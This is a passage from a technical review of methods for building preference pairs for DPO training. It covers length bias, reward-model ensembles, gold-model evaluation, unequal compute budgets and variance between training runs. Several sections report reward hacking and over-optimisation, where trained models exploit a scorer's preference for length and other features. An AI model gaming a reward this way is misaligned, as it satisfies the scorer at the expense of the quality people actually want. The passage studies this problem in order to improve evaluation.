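Each figure comes from the method's best epoch, which a developer could not identify without a judge. PEPO's advantage may be smaller when the reference policy writes all the responses, because the earlier methods then have the information they need. PEPO also must run several models to generate each answer and does not produce a single model that a developer could train further.

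### Length bias

Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses turns a scorer's mild preference for long answers into a consistent difference in length between chosen and rejected responses. Suppose quality and length are independent, and the scorer gives as much weight to one standard deviation of length as to half a standard deviation of quality. On average, the best of 8 responses is then 0.64 standard deviations longer than the mean, and the worst is 0.64 shorter. If answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, the chosen response is on average about 76 words longer than the rejected one. DPO learns this difference along with the difference in quality.

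Repeated rounds can lengthen answers further. In Xiong and colleagues' hybrid method, answers averaged 161 in length after the first round, 243 after the second and 263 after the third. Staying close to the reference policy does not prevent reliance on length. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that length explained more of the variation in implicit rewards when the KL budget was small, and more in weaker models. They suggest that a model relies on the simplest feature available when it has little capacity or little room to move away from the reference policy.

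One remedy is to train several scorers and average their scores. With four scorers whose errors are independent, the true gain from the best of 8 in the first example rises from 1.01 to 1.27. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 1.12. Xiong and colleagues describe a five-model ensemble that also subtracts a penalty for disagreement. Like averaging, the penalty helps only with errors that differ between scorers. If all five models favour long answers, it does not correct that bias. Xiong and colleagues report that this ensemble greatly reduced over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, which is indirect evidence for using it to build DPO data.

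Training the scorer on more comparisons may also help. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it.

Developers can also control for length during selection, by pairing only responses of similar length or by subtracting the estimated effect of length from the scores. In the example with 200-word answers, subtracting this effect would raise the true gain from 1.27 to 1.42. When longer answers are better, though, the subtraction would also remove some of the quality difference.

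Matching the lengths of paired responses barely changed the rate of harmful answers in Wang and colleagues' safety experiment. Rafailov and colleagues instead added a length correction to the DPO loss. This improved length-corrected win rates in some runs, but the model still over-optimised, possibly more than before, so training also exploited features other than length.

### What the gold models measured

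Liu and colleagues trained their gold model on the same human comparisons as the scorer that labelled the pairs. The gold model was different and slightly more accurate, at 76% on summaries and 70% on dialogue, but the two probably share many errors. If half of the scorer's error variance in the first example were common to both models, the gain for the best of 8 would be 1.51 when measured with the gold model, although the true gain is 1.01.

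Their results contain a likely case of this. On TL;DR, they trained one model on the human pairs with DPO and another with a simple hinge loss:

| Loss | Scorer | Gold model | AutoSxS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.4% | 76.1% | 67.7% |
| Hinge | 86.9% | 79.8% | 60.5% |

The hinge loss does better under both the scorer and the gold model, but 7 points worse under AutoSxS, the separate language-model judge. Liu and colleagues interpret the higher scorer result as reward hacking. They also chose every checkpoint by its win rate under the scorer, which favours models that suit the scorer. The human ratings are better evidence for rejection sampling because they don't depend on the shared training data.

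Xiong and colleagues used UltraRM-13B to label the original comparisons, select the DPO checkpoint and grade the final models. This is reasonable in a simulation where UltraRM stands in for people, because its scores are correct by definition. But the grades show only how well each method fitted UltraRM's scoring, including any bias towards length. As an independent check, they had GPT-4 judge responses to 100 prompts per dataset. With so few prompts, the standard error is 3 to 4 points, so multi-step RSO's 57% against DPO on dialogue could be chance. Its 60% on UltraFeedback is less likely to be, at about three standard errors above 50%.

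### Unequal budgets and single runs

A sampling method often uses more compute than its baseline. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, RSO draws 64 candidates per prompt and the main baseline draws 8. Xiong and colleagues gave every method the same number of gold labels, but multi-step RSO generated about 600,000 new responses, while offline DPO trained only on the original pairs. In such comparisons, some of the gain may come from the extra generation rather than the selection rule.

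Most results also come from one training run per method. The error bars in Barla and colleagues' comparison, for instance, measure variation between test prompts, not how much results would change if training were repeated.

Results can vary widely between training runs of the same method. Oh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B three times on randomly selected pairs with the DeBERTa judge, and its win rate on harmlessness averaged 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Two runs near 96% and one near 29% would give these figures, so a study with one run might have reported either number. More stable settings varied by 1 to 5 points. If each method's win rate has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between single runs of two methods has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, which is larger than many of the gains reported for new sampling methods.

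Results also depend on the judge. For Qwen3 1.7B with random selection on the same task, Oh and colleagues report win rates of 98% with DeBERTa, 85% with GPT-5 mini, 61% with Skywork and 60% with Beaver. Each judge had also labelled the training data for the model it graded, so the gaps reflect differences in both training and grading. Even so, they make it unsafe to compare win rates between papers that use different judges.

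### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of a way to generate pairs would keep these things equal or separate:

- **Generation:** every response counts, including discarded ones. If one method draws 64 candidates for each of 10,000 prompts, its baseline could draw 8 for each of 80,000.
- **Labelling and training:** both methods get the same number of human labels, scorer calls and training steps.
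- **Judging:** the final judge did not label the data, select checkpoints or learn from the same comparisons as the scorer. People check a sample of its verdicts, and the results account for length.
- **Capability:** standard benchmarks show whether the model has lost other skills.
- **Repetition:** each method has at least three training runs, and the results show how much they vary.

Oh and colleagues' study comes closest overall to meeting the conditions, and largely meets those on labelling and training, capability and repetition. Active selection did not win even though it used more computing, so an unequal budget cannot explain the negative result. The study's main weakness is that each model was graded by the same judge that labelled its training data. Grading each model with the other judges would have fixed this without any new training.

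The most closely matched test of rejection sampling is Liu and colleagues' comparison of RSO with a tournament among all 64 candidates. Both methods generated the same number of responses and used almost the same number of scorer comparisons. RSO beat the tournament by less than a point on AutoSxS, a much smaller lead than it had over random pairs from 8 candidates. However, the tournament method used far more training pairs, and the human raters did not assess it.

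Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training at equal KL divergence is the nearest equivalent, but the online method generated more responses and used more labels from its learned preference model.
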